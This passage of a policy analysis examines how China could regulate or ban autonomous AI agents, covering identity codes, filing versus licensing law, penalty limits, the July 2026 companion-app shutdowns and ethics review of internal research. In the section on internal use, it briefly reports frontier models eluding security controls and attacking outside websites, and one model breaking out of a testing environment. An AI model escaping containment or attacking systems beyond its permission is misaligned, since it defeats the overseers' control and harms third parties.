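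人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) compared the new regime to requiring agents to carry a certificate before they start work. But the certificate wouldn't show how autonomous an agent is. The ministry wants developers to manage permissions, communications, security, users' rights and task execution, but the published requirements don't limit what an agent may do without asking. The notice also covers only telecommunications terminals with an agent preinstalled, according to 新华网's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), so it leaves out agents on a company's own servers.

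### Identity codes for agents

A regulator enforcing a ban would also need to tell one agent from another. Item 4 of the Opinions proposes to "explore" registration platforms where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities, deployment, protocols and compliance certificates.

On 26 June 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation announced GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part national standard on how agents connect to each other. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how agents register and work together. An agent goes through verification with a registration service provider. If it passes, the provider opens an account for it and issues a unique code and digital credentials. The provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the account. Before two agents work together, each must authenticate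 the other, and the result determines what they may access.

Registration is voluntary for now, because the identity-code standards are guiding technical documents (GB/Z), which have less force than ordinary recommended standards. 证券时报's *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯* (2026) reports that Zhu Meina, a market regulation official, told a press conference that the authorities would make them mandatory in due course. More than 50 companies were already running trials. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry, expects the change only after the trials have produced enough feedback. Its *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* warns that every agent operating in China may then need a code.

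The scheme is already in use on a small scale. etnet reported that the first batch, issued on 21 July, contained more than 2,000 codes for agents in key industries. The November notice goes a little further by saying that agents on devices should carry a unique code "with reference to" the standard, though that wording leaves it unclear how binding this is. China's new five-year plan also calls for standards on agent identifiers. But according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*, the plan does not yet settle how to authenticate an agent's identity or establish its authority to act for a user.

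An identity code shows which agent is acting and who registered it, but not whether a person approved the action. The standard has a separate part on describing an agent's capabilities, and the authorities could add a field for the actions the agent may take without approval. Checking that the entry was true would require tests of behaviour, which the filing system lacks.

The work is also split between agencies. The CAC runs the filing lists, while the industry ministry and the market regulator lead on identity codes. The ministry's explanation of the standard did not mention the CAC's filing numbers. An enforcer would want the filing numbers and identity codes linked, so that withdrawing an agent's approval also cancelled its credentials.

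### How a register could expose unregistered agents

If China made the codes mandatory and gave them only to permitted agents, officials could find an undeclared agent without inspecting anyone's computer. For example, if a banned shopping agent tried to place an order with a merchant's agent, the merchant's agent would ask for its code, receive none and refuse the order. The merchant's platform would record the attempt and report the account behind it. Officials could probably trace that account to a person or company, because Chinese platforms generally verify their users' identities.

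This works only where someone asks for credentials. The same shopping agent could log in to the merchant's ordinary website with its owner's password and click the buttons, and the merchant would take it for a human customer. The merchant might notice that it fills in forms at inhuman speed, but the developer can slow the agent down. An agent that only rearranges files inside a company would never be asked for credentials.

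Developers could also register a banned agent as a less autonomous product. A company might describe its product as an assistant that asks the user before each purchase, get a code, and then release a version that doesn't ask. Once someone discovered this, revoking the code would punish the company and cut the agent off from services that demand a valid code, but it would not stop the software from running.

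The register's value would therefore depend on how many important services had to check it. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites a state television report that the aim is a unified identity framework for all AI agents. A ban would depend more on banks, payment companies, app stores and cloud providers refusing to serve unregistered agents. Those companies are few enough to supervise, and an agent that cannot use any of them is less useful to its owner.

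### Industry pacts

Some of these companies have already made voluntary promises. In July 2026 Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine and 27 other internet companies were the first to sign a pact on how agents handle personal data (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026). On 4 November the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched a broader pact with companies including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba. It has 20 founding members.

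The November pact includes risk assessment, monitoring while agents run, and circuit-breakers that stop an agent when it behaves abnormally, according to 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). It also commits companies to giving users final control over "important matters". This is narrower than the final say in the Opinions, which covers autonomous actions generally. Each company can presumably decide which matters are important.

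The institute presented the pact as a way to carry out the self-regulation that the Opinions call for. IT之家's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》* reports that the signatories will accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, but mentions no penalty for breaking the pact. The signatories also promise to help agents spread through the economy. A ban would require these companies to block products that many of them sell, and a voluntary pact is unlikely to achieve that.

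### Whether the regime reaches agents "not at all"

Existing Chinese law covers an AI agent that counts as a recommendation algorithm or a generative AI system, as DigiChina pointed out in 2025. A consumer agent built on a language model usually counts as generative AI, so its provider has to go through filing or registration. The CAC's own lists contain products that their makers call agents. An October 2026 survey concluded that the Chinese regime reaches agents "not at all", which is too strong.

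The survey's verdict is more accurate if "reaches agents" means "regulates them because they act on their own". On that reading, it was close to right about the binding rules in force in October, because autonomy does not trigger a filing or count in the published tests.

The November notice weakened that argument for phones, since manufacturers now face extra checks if a device contains an agent. More rules may follow, as Outlook India reports that China has begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents. A draft revision of the rules on internet services would also require approval from the telecommunications authorities, and a law professor quoted in 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) says those services now include agents.

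### Four systems under two definitions

The definitions give very different results when applied to particular products. The ban compared here covers any system that works through many steps without human approval of each consequential action. The tiers are estimates because officials have not published a full classification.

| System | Agent under the Opinions? | Likely tier | Covered by the ban? |
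|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Probably | Lower-risk | No, if it can only read |
| Phone assistant that pays bills | Yes | Unclear: everyday use or finance | Yes, if it can pay without asking each time |
| Coding agent that runs overnight | Yes | Lower-risk, as office work | Depends on what it can change before a person reviews its work |
| Factory controller | Yes, if it plans production; unclear if it follows fixed rules | Probably a key industry | Yes, on a literal reading |

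**The chatbot** perceives a question, chooses search terms, runs the search, remembers what it found and replies. A strict official could conclude that it has all five abilities, although few people would call it an agent. It stays outside the ban because reading a web page normally changes nothing. Adding one tool that fills in forms on the pages it visits would let it make a booking or post a comment, which could bring it under the ban.

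**The phone assistant** is a product the Chinese government wants, since item 22 of the Opinions includes bill payment among the services agents should improve. The ban does not cover the assistant if it shows each bill and waits for the user to approve it. But users will want to give it standing instructions, such as to pay any electricity bill under 300 yuan. The assistant is then illegal under the ban as worded, because the user has approved a type of payment in advance but not each payment. Yet a bank's direct debit does much the same thing, and nobody proposes to ban that. One possible difference is that a direct debit pays a fixed recipient under a fixed rule, whereas the assistant interprets a message and decides whether it is a genuine bill. A law could allow standing instructions when the user has fixed both the recipient and a maximum amount.

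Whether the ban covers a **coding agent** depends on what the agent can do without a person's approval. Coding agents look like the clearest target because they may take hundreds of steps while their owners sleep, but Item 16 of the Opinions promotes software engineering agents that write and test code. If an agent works on a separate copy of the code and an engineer reads the changes before they go into the product, a person has approved the only step with lasting consequences. An agent that can install software, send messages or change the live product can take such steps without approval. Working on a separate copy is safe only while the agent stays inside its workspace, so an inspector would have to examine the workspace as well as the agent. Outlook India reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called on 1 September for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass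 such workspaces and attack outside systems.

**The factory controller** causes the opposite problem. Item 17 of the Opinions supports agents that adjust schedules and connect to robots and production lines. Such a system may change a machine's settings thousands of times a day, too often for a person to approve each change, and a bad setting can injure someone. A literal ban would shut it down, and perhaps a lot of older automation too, because conventional controllers also read sensors, store data and act on the results. Advocates of a ban mostly don't want this. Aguirre's proposal avoids it by covering only systems that are also general, which excludes a controller that can only run one production line. Drafters could add a similar condition, but they would then have to define generality, which is no easier to measure than autonomy.

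### A definition that officials could test

Drafters could avoid much of this difficulty if they defined the ban by the actions a system takes. The law would list actions such as making payments, messaging outsiders, deleting data, installing software and changing access rights. A covered system would need a person's fresh confirmation before each one, with narrow exceptions for fixed instructions and single-purpose machinery.

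Officials could test this through the accounts that companies already open for them. They might set 200 tasks that could lead the product to take a listed action, and fail it if it makes even one payment without approval. Passing would not prove that the product always gets approval first, but the test would give officials and companies a more definite standard than the word "autonomous".

Developers would look for ways around a requirement for user approval. A product could ask the user to approve a whole plan with 40 steps, most of which the user will not read. Or it could ask so often that people tap "yes" without looking, which would still put a human approval on record for every action. A rule could require the confirmation screen to show the amount and the recipient, and could limit how many actions one tap may cover, but people could still approve actions without paying attention.

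Many agents let the user choose whether they ask for approval before each action, and these are the hardest case for a ban. If the law banned every product that can run without asking, it would remove a large share of the coding tools that the Opinions promote. If it banned only the use of that mode, the company could file a compliant product, and the user who changed the setting would be the offender.

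## Turning a filing duty into a prohibition

Even with a definition that officials can test, the CAC would need the legal power to refuse an agent whose maker has filed complete and accurate papers. The filing rules do not explicitly give it that power. China could create it in five ways. The CAC could stop accepting filings for agents, publish a notice against them, or amend one of its own rules. The State Council could issue a regulation, or the national legislature could pass a law. The CAC can act within months but can set only small fines, so heavy penalties would have to come from the State Council or the legislature, which usually take years to act.

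### Why China calls the system filing

Under Article 2 of the Administrative Licensing Law, in force since July 2004, an authority grants a licence when it examines an application and permits the applicant to carry on a particular activity. Articles 14 to 17 set out who may create a licensing requirement. The national legislature can create one by law. Where there is no law, the State Council can do so by regulation or, if necessary, by decision. Local legislatures and provincial governments have narrower powers. An agency such as the CAC cannot create a licence or attach new conditions to one, though its rules can add detail to a licence that a higher body has created.

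The CAC and three ministries set up the algorithm filing in a departmental rule, so they could not lawfully have made it a licence. That is probably the main reason it is called a filing. The 2023 Measures seem to reflect the same limit, because Article 23 requires AI providers to obtain any licence prescribed by a law or State Council regulation but creates none itself.

A procedure called "filing" can still count as disguised licensing, which the State Council's General Office ordered a clean-up of in January 2022. Its definition covers filings, certifications and annual inspections if people may start an activity only after they apply and get approval. The generative AI filing comes close to that description, since a chatbot can't go online until the testers are satisfied. The resemblance would be clearer still if the CAC used the procedure to refuse a whole class of products.

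Calling the process a filing rather than a licence also frees the CAC from some duties. A licensing authority must normally decide within 20 working days, and if it refuses, it must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal or sue. If it later withdraws a valid licence because the law or the circumstances have changed, it must compensate the holder. A company whose AI filing has stalled has no written decision to take to court, so the CAC can easily refuse without issuing one, at least until someone with enough at stake contests it.

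### What the CAC can punish on its own authority

Similar limits apply to penalties. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), only a law can create penalties that restrict personal freedom, such as detention. A State Council regulation can create any other kind, including the closure of a business. A departmental rule can spell out penalties that a law or regulation already provides. If there are no such penalties, Article 13 allows the rule to create only warnings, public criticism and fines below a limit that the State Council sets. Article 16 bars lower documents, including policy papers such as the 2026 Agent Opinions, from creating any penalty.

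The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021) limits the fines a ministry can set to 100,000 yuan (about US$15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the offence concerns life, health or financial security and has caused harm. Higher fines need the State Council's approval. According to Mondaq's summary of later guidelines, the maximum fine in a range can be no more than ten times the minimum, except in critical matters such as life, health and financial security.

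| Instrument | Strongest sanction apart from a fine | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 recommendation algorithm provisions | Suspension of "information updates" | 100,000 yuan |
| 2023 Measures | Suspension of the service | None of their own |
| Human-like interaction measures | Order to stop the service | 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 after harm to life or health |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Closure of websites or apps, loss of business licence | 2 million yuan in grave cases, 10 million in the gravest |
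| Personal Information Protection Law | Closure of the business, loss of business licence | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

The two ceilings in the human-like interaction measures match the State Council's limits, so the drafters set them as high as they could without special approval. The 2023 Measures are milder. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) says the draft included fines and the termination of services, but the final Article 21 dropped both. Officials now ask for corrections first and suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. They can still impose the heavier fines in other laws where those apply.

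The 2022 provisions are poorly suited to agents. They let officials suspend "information updates", which hurts a news feed because it needs new items. But an agent that pays invoices publishes nothing, so it is unclear what officials would be suspending.

Suppose a company earns 30 million yuan a year from an agent that the CAC has prohibited by departmental rule. The ordinary maximum fine equals about 29 hours of that income. The company could lose far more through confiscation of illegal gains under Article 28 of the Administrative Penalty Law, but officials would have to work out how much of its income came from the agent. They also couldn't fine the company more than once for the same violation, though continuing to run the agent after an order to stop might count as a new one.

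The large fines in the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law punish weak security, failure to remove forbidden content, and misuse of personal data. An agent that pays suppliers without asking for approval may involve none of these. The Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI gives companies no duty that an autonomous product would breach. Officials could therefore use these laws against an agent that leaks customer records, but not against an agent just because it is autonomous.

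The CAC's authority to shut a service down on its own is also doubtful. Article 9 of the Administrative Penalty Law lists restrictions on business and orders to suspend it as penalties, and under Article 13 departmental rules cannot create such penalties. Yet both the 2023 Measures and the human-like interaction measures let officials halt a service where no higher law provides for this. The CAC could argue that such an order is a correction rather than a penalty, but that defence is not secure because the 2021 notice forbids drafters to disguise penalties as other administrative measures. A company may sue over a penalty, but a large platform that needs the CAC's goodwill for its other products has good reason not to.

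Authorities also may not base a penalty on unpublished provisions, so the CAC could not fine a company for failing a test whose criteria it has not published. The 2021 notice forbids officials from ordering every business in a field to suspend operations or close before they have established what each one did wrong. Officials enforcing a ban would therefore have to show that a particular product acted without approval, even if everyone in the industry knew that most such products do.

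### From a stalled filing to a statute

The CAC could start immediately by sending agent filings back with more questions. This requires no new rules, attracts little attention, and is easy to reverse. But the 2022 provisions allow refusal only for incomplete paperwork, and the more products the CAC stalls for the same unstated reason, the more filing looks like an undeclared licensing system. Stalling would also affect only companies that disclose that they make agents, and provincial offices might apply different standards.

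Within days, the CAC could issue a notice telling every provincial office to treat a product as unsafe if it can spend money or delete files without the user's fresh confirmation. But a notice cannot create a licence or a penalty, and under the State Council's 2021 document, any penalty created that way is void. A notice is stronger when it adds requirements to an existing licence. On 6 November, for example, the industry ministry attached agent checks to the network licence that phones already needed.

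By itself, the CAC could do no more than amend a departmental rule. It could add a list of consequential actions to the 2023 Measures and drop the public-opinion test for products able to take those actions. It could also require companies to file again before giving a product a new power to act. Article 14 of the human-like interaction measures, which forbids companies from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors, is a precedent for an outright ban in such a rule.

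That precedent has a firmer legal basis than an agent ban would. Under the Legislation Law, a departmental rule that reduces people's rights or adds to their duties must be based on a law or a State Council instrument. 贾 and 龙 (2026) observed in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that the draft human-like measures had to draw on general laws because China has no AI statute. The draft cited eight laws and regulations, including the State Council's regulation on protecting minors online. No comparable law targets software that acts on its own. The CAC would have to rely on general security duties, as it has before for less drastic rules.

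A mandatory national standard could strengthen the CAC's position. Article 25 of the Standardization Law forbids selling or providing products and services that do not meet mandatory standards. China has reportedly begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents. If it required confirmation before each payment, supplying an agent that pays without confirmation would be illegal under a statute. A standard that covered only data security and content would not make supplying such an agent illegal.

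A State Council regulation would remove most of these difficulties. It could turn the filing into a real licence and extend it to agents that companies use internally. It could also set fines well above the CAC's ceiling, provide for closure, and give the CAC, the industry ministry and the market regulator one set of instructions. The State Council could create the licence faster by issuing a decision, although under the Licensing Law it should then follow up with a law or regulation.

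Only a law passed by the legislature could provide for detention or create a crime. A ban that reached individuals as well as companies would probably need such a law. Laws usually take a long time to pass, but the legislature's Standing Committee can act quickly in an emergency. On 24 February 2020, about a month after the lockdown of Wuhan, it adopted a decision that banned the eating of wild land animals. It could ban agents in the same way after a serious accident involving one. Without such an accident, the government would need some other reason to treat agents as urgent, and at present it promotes them.

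Officials could combine these routes by first stalling filings, then issuing a rule within the year and asking the State Council for higher fines. The 2021 notice provides for part of this sequence by requiring a ministry that has set a fine by urgent rule to ask for a law or regulation to establish it if the fine needs to last.

### How long rules take, and the missing AI law

The CAC has produced binding AI rules quickly.

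| Instrument | Draft or plan published | Issued | In force | Time from draft to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Measures | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |
| Human-like interaction measures | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 6½ months |
| State Council regulation on network data security | 14 November 2021 | September 2024 | 1 January 2025 | 3 years and 1½ months |
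| AI law | June 2023 (plan only) | No | No | Over 3 years so far, with no official draft |

PwC gives the dates for the 2023 Measures, and Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* gives those for the human-like measures. Almost half the time for the human-like measures came after the CAC issued the final text, which gave companies three months to prepare. An agent ban would probably need at least as long a preparation period, because businesses would have to replace software they already use. A short regulation on agents might take less time overall than the network data regulation, which covered a broad and contested field.

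The AI law first appeared in the State Council's legislative plan in June 2023. Officials have talked about it more often this year, but their commitments vary. In March the Standing Committee promised further research on AI legislation in its annual report (Cao and Jiang, 2026, *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*). The State Council went further in its May plan, promising to speed up comprehensive legislation. Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng repeated that promise at a press conference the same month (Global Times, *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*). However, none of the 14 drafts the plan schedules for the legislature is an AI law, according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

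The most recent statement came on 3 November 2026 from Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that he promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. He also promised legislation for particular uses of AI and safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle. He named no date, and the report does not mention agents. Three days later the Standing Committee ended a session in which it adopted laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among them, though the committee also ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

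Scholars are still writing their own drafts, and Caixin reported in October that a group at Zhejiang University had published one. Some in the legal system see an advantage in waiting. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, argued in People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* that trying to write perfect rules for a new technology is unrealistic and could stifle it.

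The ministries regulate one kind of product at a time, and the November notice on phones and the planned agent standard both fit this pattern. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes this year's measures on AI ethics, agents and human-like services as a move from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules. A ban on agents is therefore much more likely to come through a departmental rule than a chapter in a general AI law.

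### The July 2026 shutdowns

The closest China has come to removing a kind of AI agent from the market was in July 2026, when ByteDance and Alibaba switched off the custom characters in their main chatbot apps. These products were called agents but were mostly characters to chat with, not software that acts unsupervised. The case is still useful because it involved a new departmental rule, a vague definition and China's two largest consumer AI apps.

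The December 2025 draft of the human-like interaction measures, as published by Huanqiu, covered any service that imitates a person and interacts emotionally with the public. The final version narrowed this to *sustained* emotional interaction, so tutoring, question-answering and research tools fall outside it unless they involve such interaction.

Companion services for adults remained legal. Article 6, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures (2026), encourages companionship for the elderly. But providers may not flatter users into dependence, manipulate them into bad decisions, or aim to replace their social lives. They must remind users that they are talking to a machine, prompt them about the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Virtual partners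 and relatives are banned for all minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any other human-like service.

The measures also extended the filing system. A provider must assess its service and report to the provincial CAC office when it launches the service, adds a human-like function, or makes a major technical change. The same duty applies when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check the assessment and the filing. Provincial offices review the reports every year and may inspect the company on site. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that internal use probably falls outside the measures, just as it falls outside the 2023 Measures.

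On Friday 3 July, ByteDance told Doubao users that the app's agent feature would close on 15 July. According to Chen, the company attributed the closure to "product function adjustments" in its notice and did not cite the new rules. The next morning, Alibaba announced that Qwen would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July, and its wider agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao app on 30 June.

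The closures affected Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March, and Qwen, which had about 166 million, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Only some of those users used the characters. People had built tutors, role-playing partners and assistants with a fixed personality, some modelled on dead relatives. One user told Fortune (2026) that it felt as if her parents had forced her and her character apart. TechNode (2026) reported that both apps would let people view old conversations until 15 October, but Chen reported that Qwen users would lose access at the shutdown.

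General-purpose chatbots and work agents remained available. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026) noted that the rules spared productivity tools. ByteDance kept Maoxiang, a separate app for chatting with characters, and directed Doubao users to it. Smaller companion apps also kept operating.

The companies removed more than the measures required, including characters for adults, which the measures permit, and tutors and task helpers, most of which the measures don't cover. ByteDance sent people to Maoxiang, so it presumably did not think companion characters were illegal. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that the two companies cited uncertainty about the rules, because the authorities had not yet published detailed standards. Users suggested identity checks or paid access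 as milder ways to protect children.

The companies' caution is defensible. When users write the characters, a provider can't easily tell whether someone is using a "history tutor" as a romantic companion. Checking millions of characters would cost more than closing the feature, and moving companions to a separate app keeps any trouble away from the main one. ByteDance more likely feared that officials would suspend Doubao itself or have app stores remove it, since a fine of 200,000 yuan is too small for the company to explain the decision.

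A ban on autonomous agents could lead the developers of large consumer apps to remove more features than the rule required, with very little enforcement work by the CAC. If the CAC prohibited agents from taking "consequential actions" without approval and left the phrase vague, ByteDance and Alibaba might remove payments, bookings and file deletion from Doubao and Qwen. The CAC might not want that result, since the government hopes agents will spread through the economy.

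The companies also had less to lose from the July closures than they would from a ban on autonomous agents. Analysts told Lv that the closures were a compliance adjustment, not a retreat from AI. Agents that shop and write software are closer to what these companies hope to sell, so the companies would have more reason to argue about the wording of a ban, ask for exemptions and keep products running under other names.

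Demand continued after the features disappeared. Users could move to Maoxiang or to smaller apps, where compliance was less certain. Just Security points out that Maoxiang's privacy policy still described age checks as something the platform "may" require, and that children could register with an adult's identity number. People who wanted a banned agent would look for similar gaps, and a small developer with one product has less to fear from the CAC than a company with dozens of products.

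董慧娟 and 汪彬 argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that the measures define their key terms poorly and leave unclear which companies they regulate. They recommend a general definition followed by a list of examples, with separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Separate duties would also suit an agent ban, because they would settle how far a model's maker is responsible for an agent that someone else builds on it.

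### The game-approval freezes

The July shutdowns removed existing features but did not rule out new companion services. By contrast, China's video game regulator has twice stopped approving new games while leaving existing ones alone.

A publisher in China needs an approval number before it can sell an online game. The regulator twice stopped issuing these numbers without formally announcing a ban. It first stopped at the end of March 2018, while the government was moving approvals to an office under the party's propaganda department, and resumed in December. It stopped again after July 2021, as the state tightened limits on how long children could play, and resumed on 11 April 2022 by approving 45 games, none of them from Tencent or NetEase, the two largest publishers.

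During the freezes, games that already had an approval number stayed on sale, while new ones had to wait whatever their content. Tencent could let people in China play its mobile version of the shooting game PUBG but couldn't charge them, because the game had no approval for sales. After more than a year, it closed the game in May 2019 and moved players to a similar one that did have approval. The freezes affected the whole industry. By the industry's own figures, sales growth slowed to about 5 per cent in 2018, and sales fell by about 10 per cent in 2022, though the limits on children and a weak economy also contributed to the fall.

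The freezes are good evidence that a Chinese regulator can hold back a profitable industry for most of a year just by not issuing approval numbers. They are weaker evidence about what the CAC could do, because games openly require permission before sale, whereas the CAC would be relying on a filing. Games are also easier to recognise than agents, which a developer can file as chatbots.

A freeze on agents would also leave current products in place. Any agents among the roughly 2,200 services and applications already on the generative AI lists could keep running, and their makers would benefit from having no new competitors. Chatbots on the lists could become agents through an update, whereas a new game cannot be released under an old game's approval number. To close that gap, the CAC would need a rule with a deadline for existing products, and someone would have to search the filings for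 the products it covered.

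## Research, training and internal use outside the filing rules

The largest gap in the filing system, for a ban on agents, is that a freeze on filings would not affect an agent that its developer never offers to anyone. The 2023 Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Such an organisation can train a model of any size and let it act on the organisation's own computers without telling the CAC.

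### The exemption in Article 2

The exemption covers companies, research institutes, universities and other bodies that develop or apply generative AI, as long as it is "not provided to the public within the territory" (未向境内公众提供).

The April 2023 draft had no such clause. It covered the development and use of generative AI products to serve the public in China, so purely internal use was arguably already outside it, and the final text made this explicit. Pi (2024) writes in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* that the final text exempted scientific research and industrial applications, which the drafters had at first meant to include, and takes this as a sign of China's commitment to AI research. The drafters made other concessions in the same revision, including turning some obligations on training data into guidelines, so the exemption was probably a deliberate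 choice in favour of industry. Officials would have to reverse it to enforce a ban on internal agents.

The Measures don't define "public". Bit Wise reports that officials sometimes extend filing to business-only products. These reports are second-hand and no published decision supports them, but the practice would make sense, because a bank that buys a chatbot may offer it to millions of depositors. An official could stretch the word further to cover a university that gives a model to 40,000 students, but it is hard to see how it could cover a company's own research staff.

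The words "within the territory" leave a second gap in the 2023 Measures. If a developer in Hangzhou trained an agent and sold it only to customers abroad, the Measures would not require the developer to file.

Internal systems matter because a developer can start using a model as soon as it has one, some time before the public gets access. Chinese developers are also close to the frontier. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

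Some of this year's worst incidents happened in testing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI eluded security controls over the summer and attacked other organisations' websites. They also report that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, broke out of a testing environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to breach other companies' sites. A Chinese developer running similar tests on an unreleased model would not have had to file anything beforehand.

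### A laboratory with an unreleased agent

Suppose a company in Shanghai has a chatbot on file with the CAC. It then trains a stronger model that it uses only internally. It gives this model access to 2,000 AI chips and tells it to find cheaper ways to train the next model. The agent edits code, runs experiments overnight and uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. Researchers read a summary in the morning.

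Under Article 19 of the 2023 Measures, as Pi describes it, CAC officials inspecting the chatbot can ask the provider where its training data came from, how staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works. This power covers only services offered to the public. Inspectors could therefore know a good deal about the company's old model but have no right under the Measures to ask about the new one, which is not offered to the public.

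Other laws still apply to the laboratory. The table gives the main ones.

| Duty | When it applies to the laboratory | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing, generative AI filing, application registration | Only once the company offers the agent to the public | Nothing before then |
| Graded network protection under the Cybersecurity Law | The company runs a network important enough to file with the police | The network's purpose, structure and security |
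| Incident reporting | A serious security incident occurs | What went wrong, afterwards |
| Data security rules | The company handles "important data" | The results of a yearly risk assessment |
| Personal information rules | The training data or the agent's files contain personal information | Usually nothing, since the company keeps its own assessment |
| Energy review | The company builds a large data centre | Expected electricity use |
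| Science and technology ethics review | The research carries ethical risks | Committee records, and the research plan in listed cases |
| Export registration | The company transfers listed technology abroad | The recipient, destination, use and value |
| Foreign investment security review | A foreign investor seeks control of the company | The deal and its parties |

Other rules could also apply, depending on what the agent works on. If it looked for software flaws, the company would have to follow the 2021 provisions on security vulnerabilities, which restrict publishing a flaw before the maker has fixed it. If it designed experiments on dangerous pathogens, biosecurity law would apply to the people who carried out the experiments.

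Ethics review is the only one of these duties that considers autonomy. The others depend on data, networks, buildings, borders or owners. If the agent broke into another company's server, the laboratory would have to report a serious incident and the police could investigate a computer crime, but the officials involved might not have known about the agent before then.

The planned mandatory standard for agents may add another duty. China's standards authority, 国家标准委 (2026), lists it as basic security requirements for "agent applications". The Chinese word for "application" can mean a product or simply the use of something, so it is unclear from the title whether the standard covers internal agents. The Standardization Law forbids producing substandard products as well as selling them, and officials could argue that a company "produces" an agent it builds for itself. That argument would be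 much easier to make if the standard mentioned internal use.

### Science and technology ethics review

Ethics review is the only existing procedure that can stop a project before the research begins. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review, which took effect on 1 December 2023. Universities, institutes and companies that work on life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research touches sensitive ethical questions. The committee has at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation, and can approve a project, ask for changes or reject it.

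Certain projects also need a second review by outside experts, which the local authority or the sector's regulator organises. The 2023 list names seven kinds of research, and three of them concern AI:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms able to mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous automated decision systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

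The list names highly autonomous systems, but only for risky settings. A surgical robot or a self-driving lorry plainly qualifies. The Shanghai company would say that its agent works on code in a data centre, where nobody can get hurt. Officials could answer that an AI system that improves other AI systems is itself a safety risk, and they could probably publish that interpretation without amending the measures. The company would then need the experts' approval before developing the agent, even if it never meant to release it. Of the possible changes to existing practice, this would be the easiest way to bring internal research under official review.

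The experts normally answer within 30 days, and the company's committee must then check the project at least every six months. An exception applies where the state already controls an activity through an approval that includes ethical conditions. This could spare some public products a second review, but not an unreleased agent, because it needs no approval.

China has since written ethics rules specifically for AI. Under the industry ministry's August 2025 draft, committees were to consider whether a system is fair, controllable and explainable, and whether someone can be held responsible for it. The draft kept the three AI entries on the list for expert review. Zhao describes the rules that followed in 2026 as baseline guidelines for AI development. More guidelines are apparently coming, since Ding and Anderson report that the state planning agency said in early November that it was speeding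 up ethical guidelines for developers.

The first stage is the weak point. A company appoints the committee that judges its research, and the company or the committee decides whether a project belongs on the list. A company that leaves its agent off the list avoids review by outside experts, and officials have no test accounts they could use to discover the omission.

The penalties also work better against universities than against rich companies. The Science and Technology Progress Law forbids research that harms national security or the public interest or breaches scientific ethics, which gives a ban on dangerous research some basis in statute. But its main sanctions are orders to correct the breach, loss of state money and exclusion from state-funded projects, and a laboratory that pays for its own chips could ignore most of these.

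China has gone further once, after a scandal in November 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. A court jailed him for practising medicine illegally, and in December 2020 the legislature made it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned embryos. The case shows that China can turn an ethical rule into a criminal ban within about two years. But implanting an embryo requires a patient and a clinic, while a company can run an agent on its own servers with far fewer witnesses.

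To stop the Shanghai project, the science ministry or the industry ministry would have to put all autonomous agents on the list, not just those used in risky settings. It would also have to have outsiders do the first review and let them test the agent. The review would have to cover everyday use too, because a company could otherwise call its agent a research project for the six months it took to build and an ordinary office tool afterwards.

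### The draft export controls

Officials would still need to define which models and agents are powerful enough to need review. They set out such thresholds in a draft about exports on 16 October 2026.

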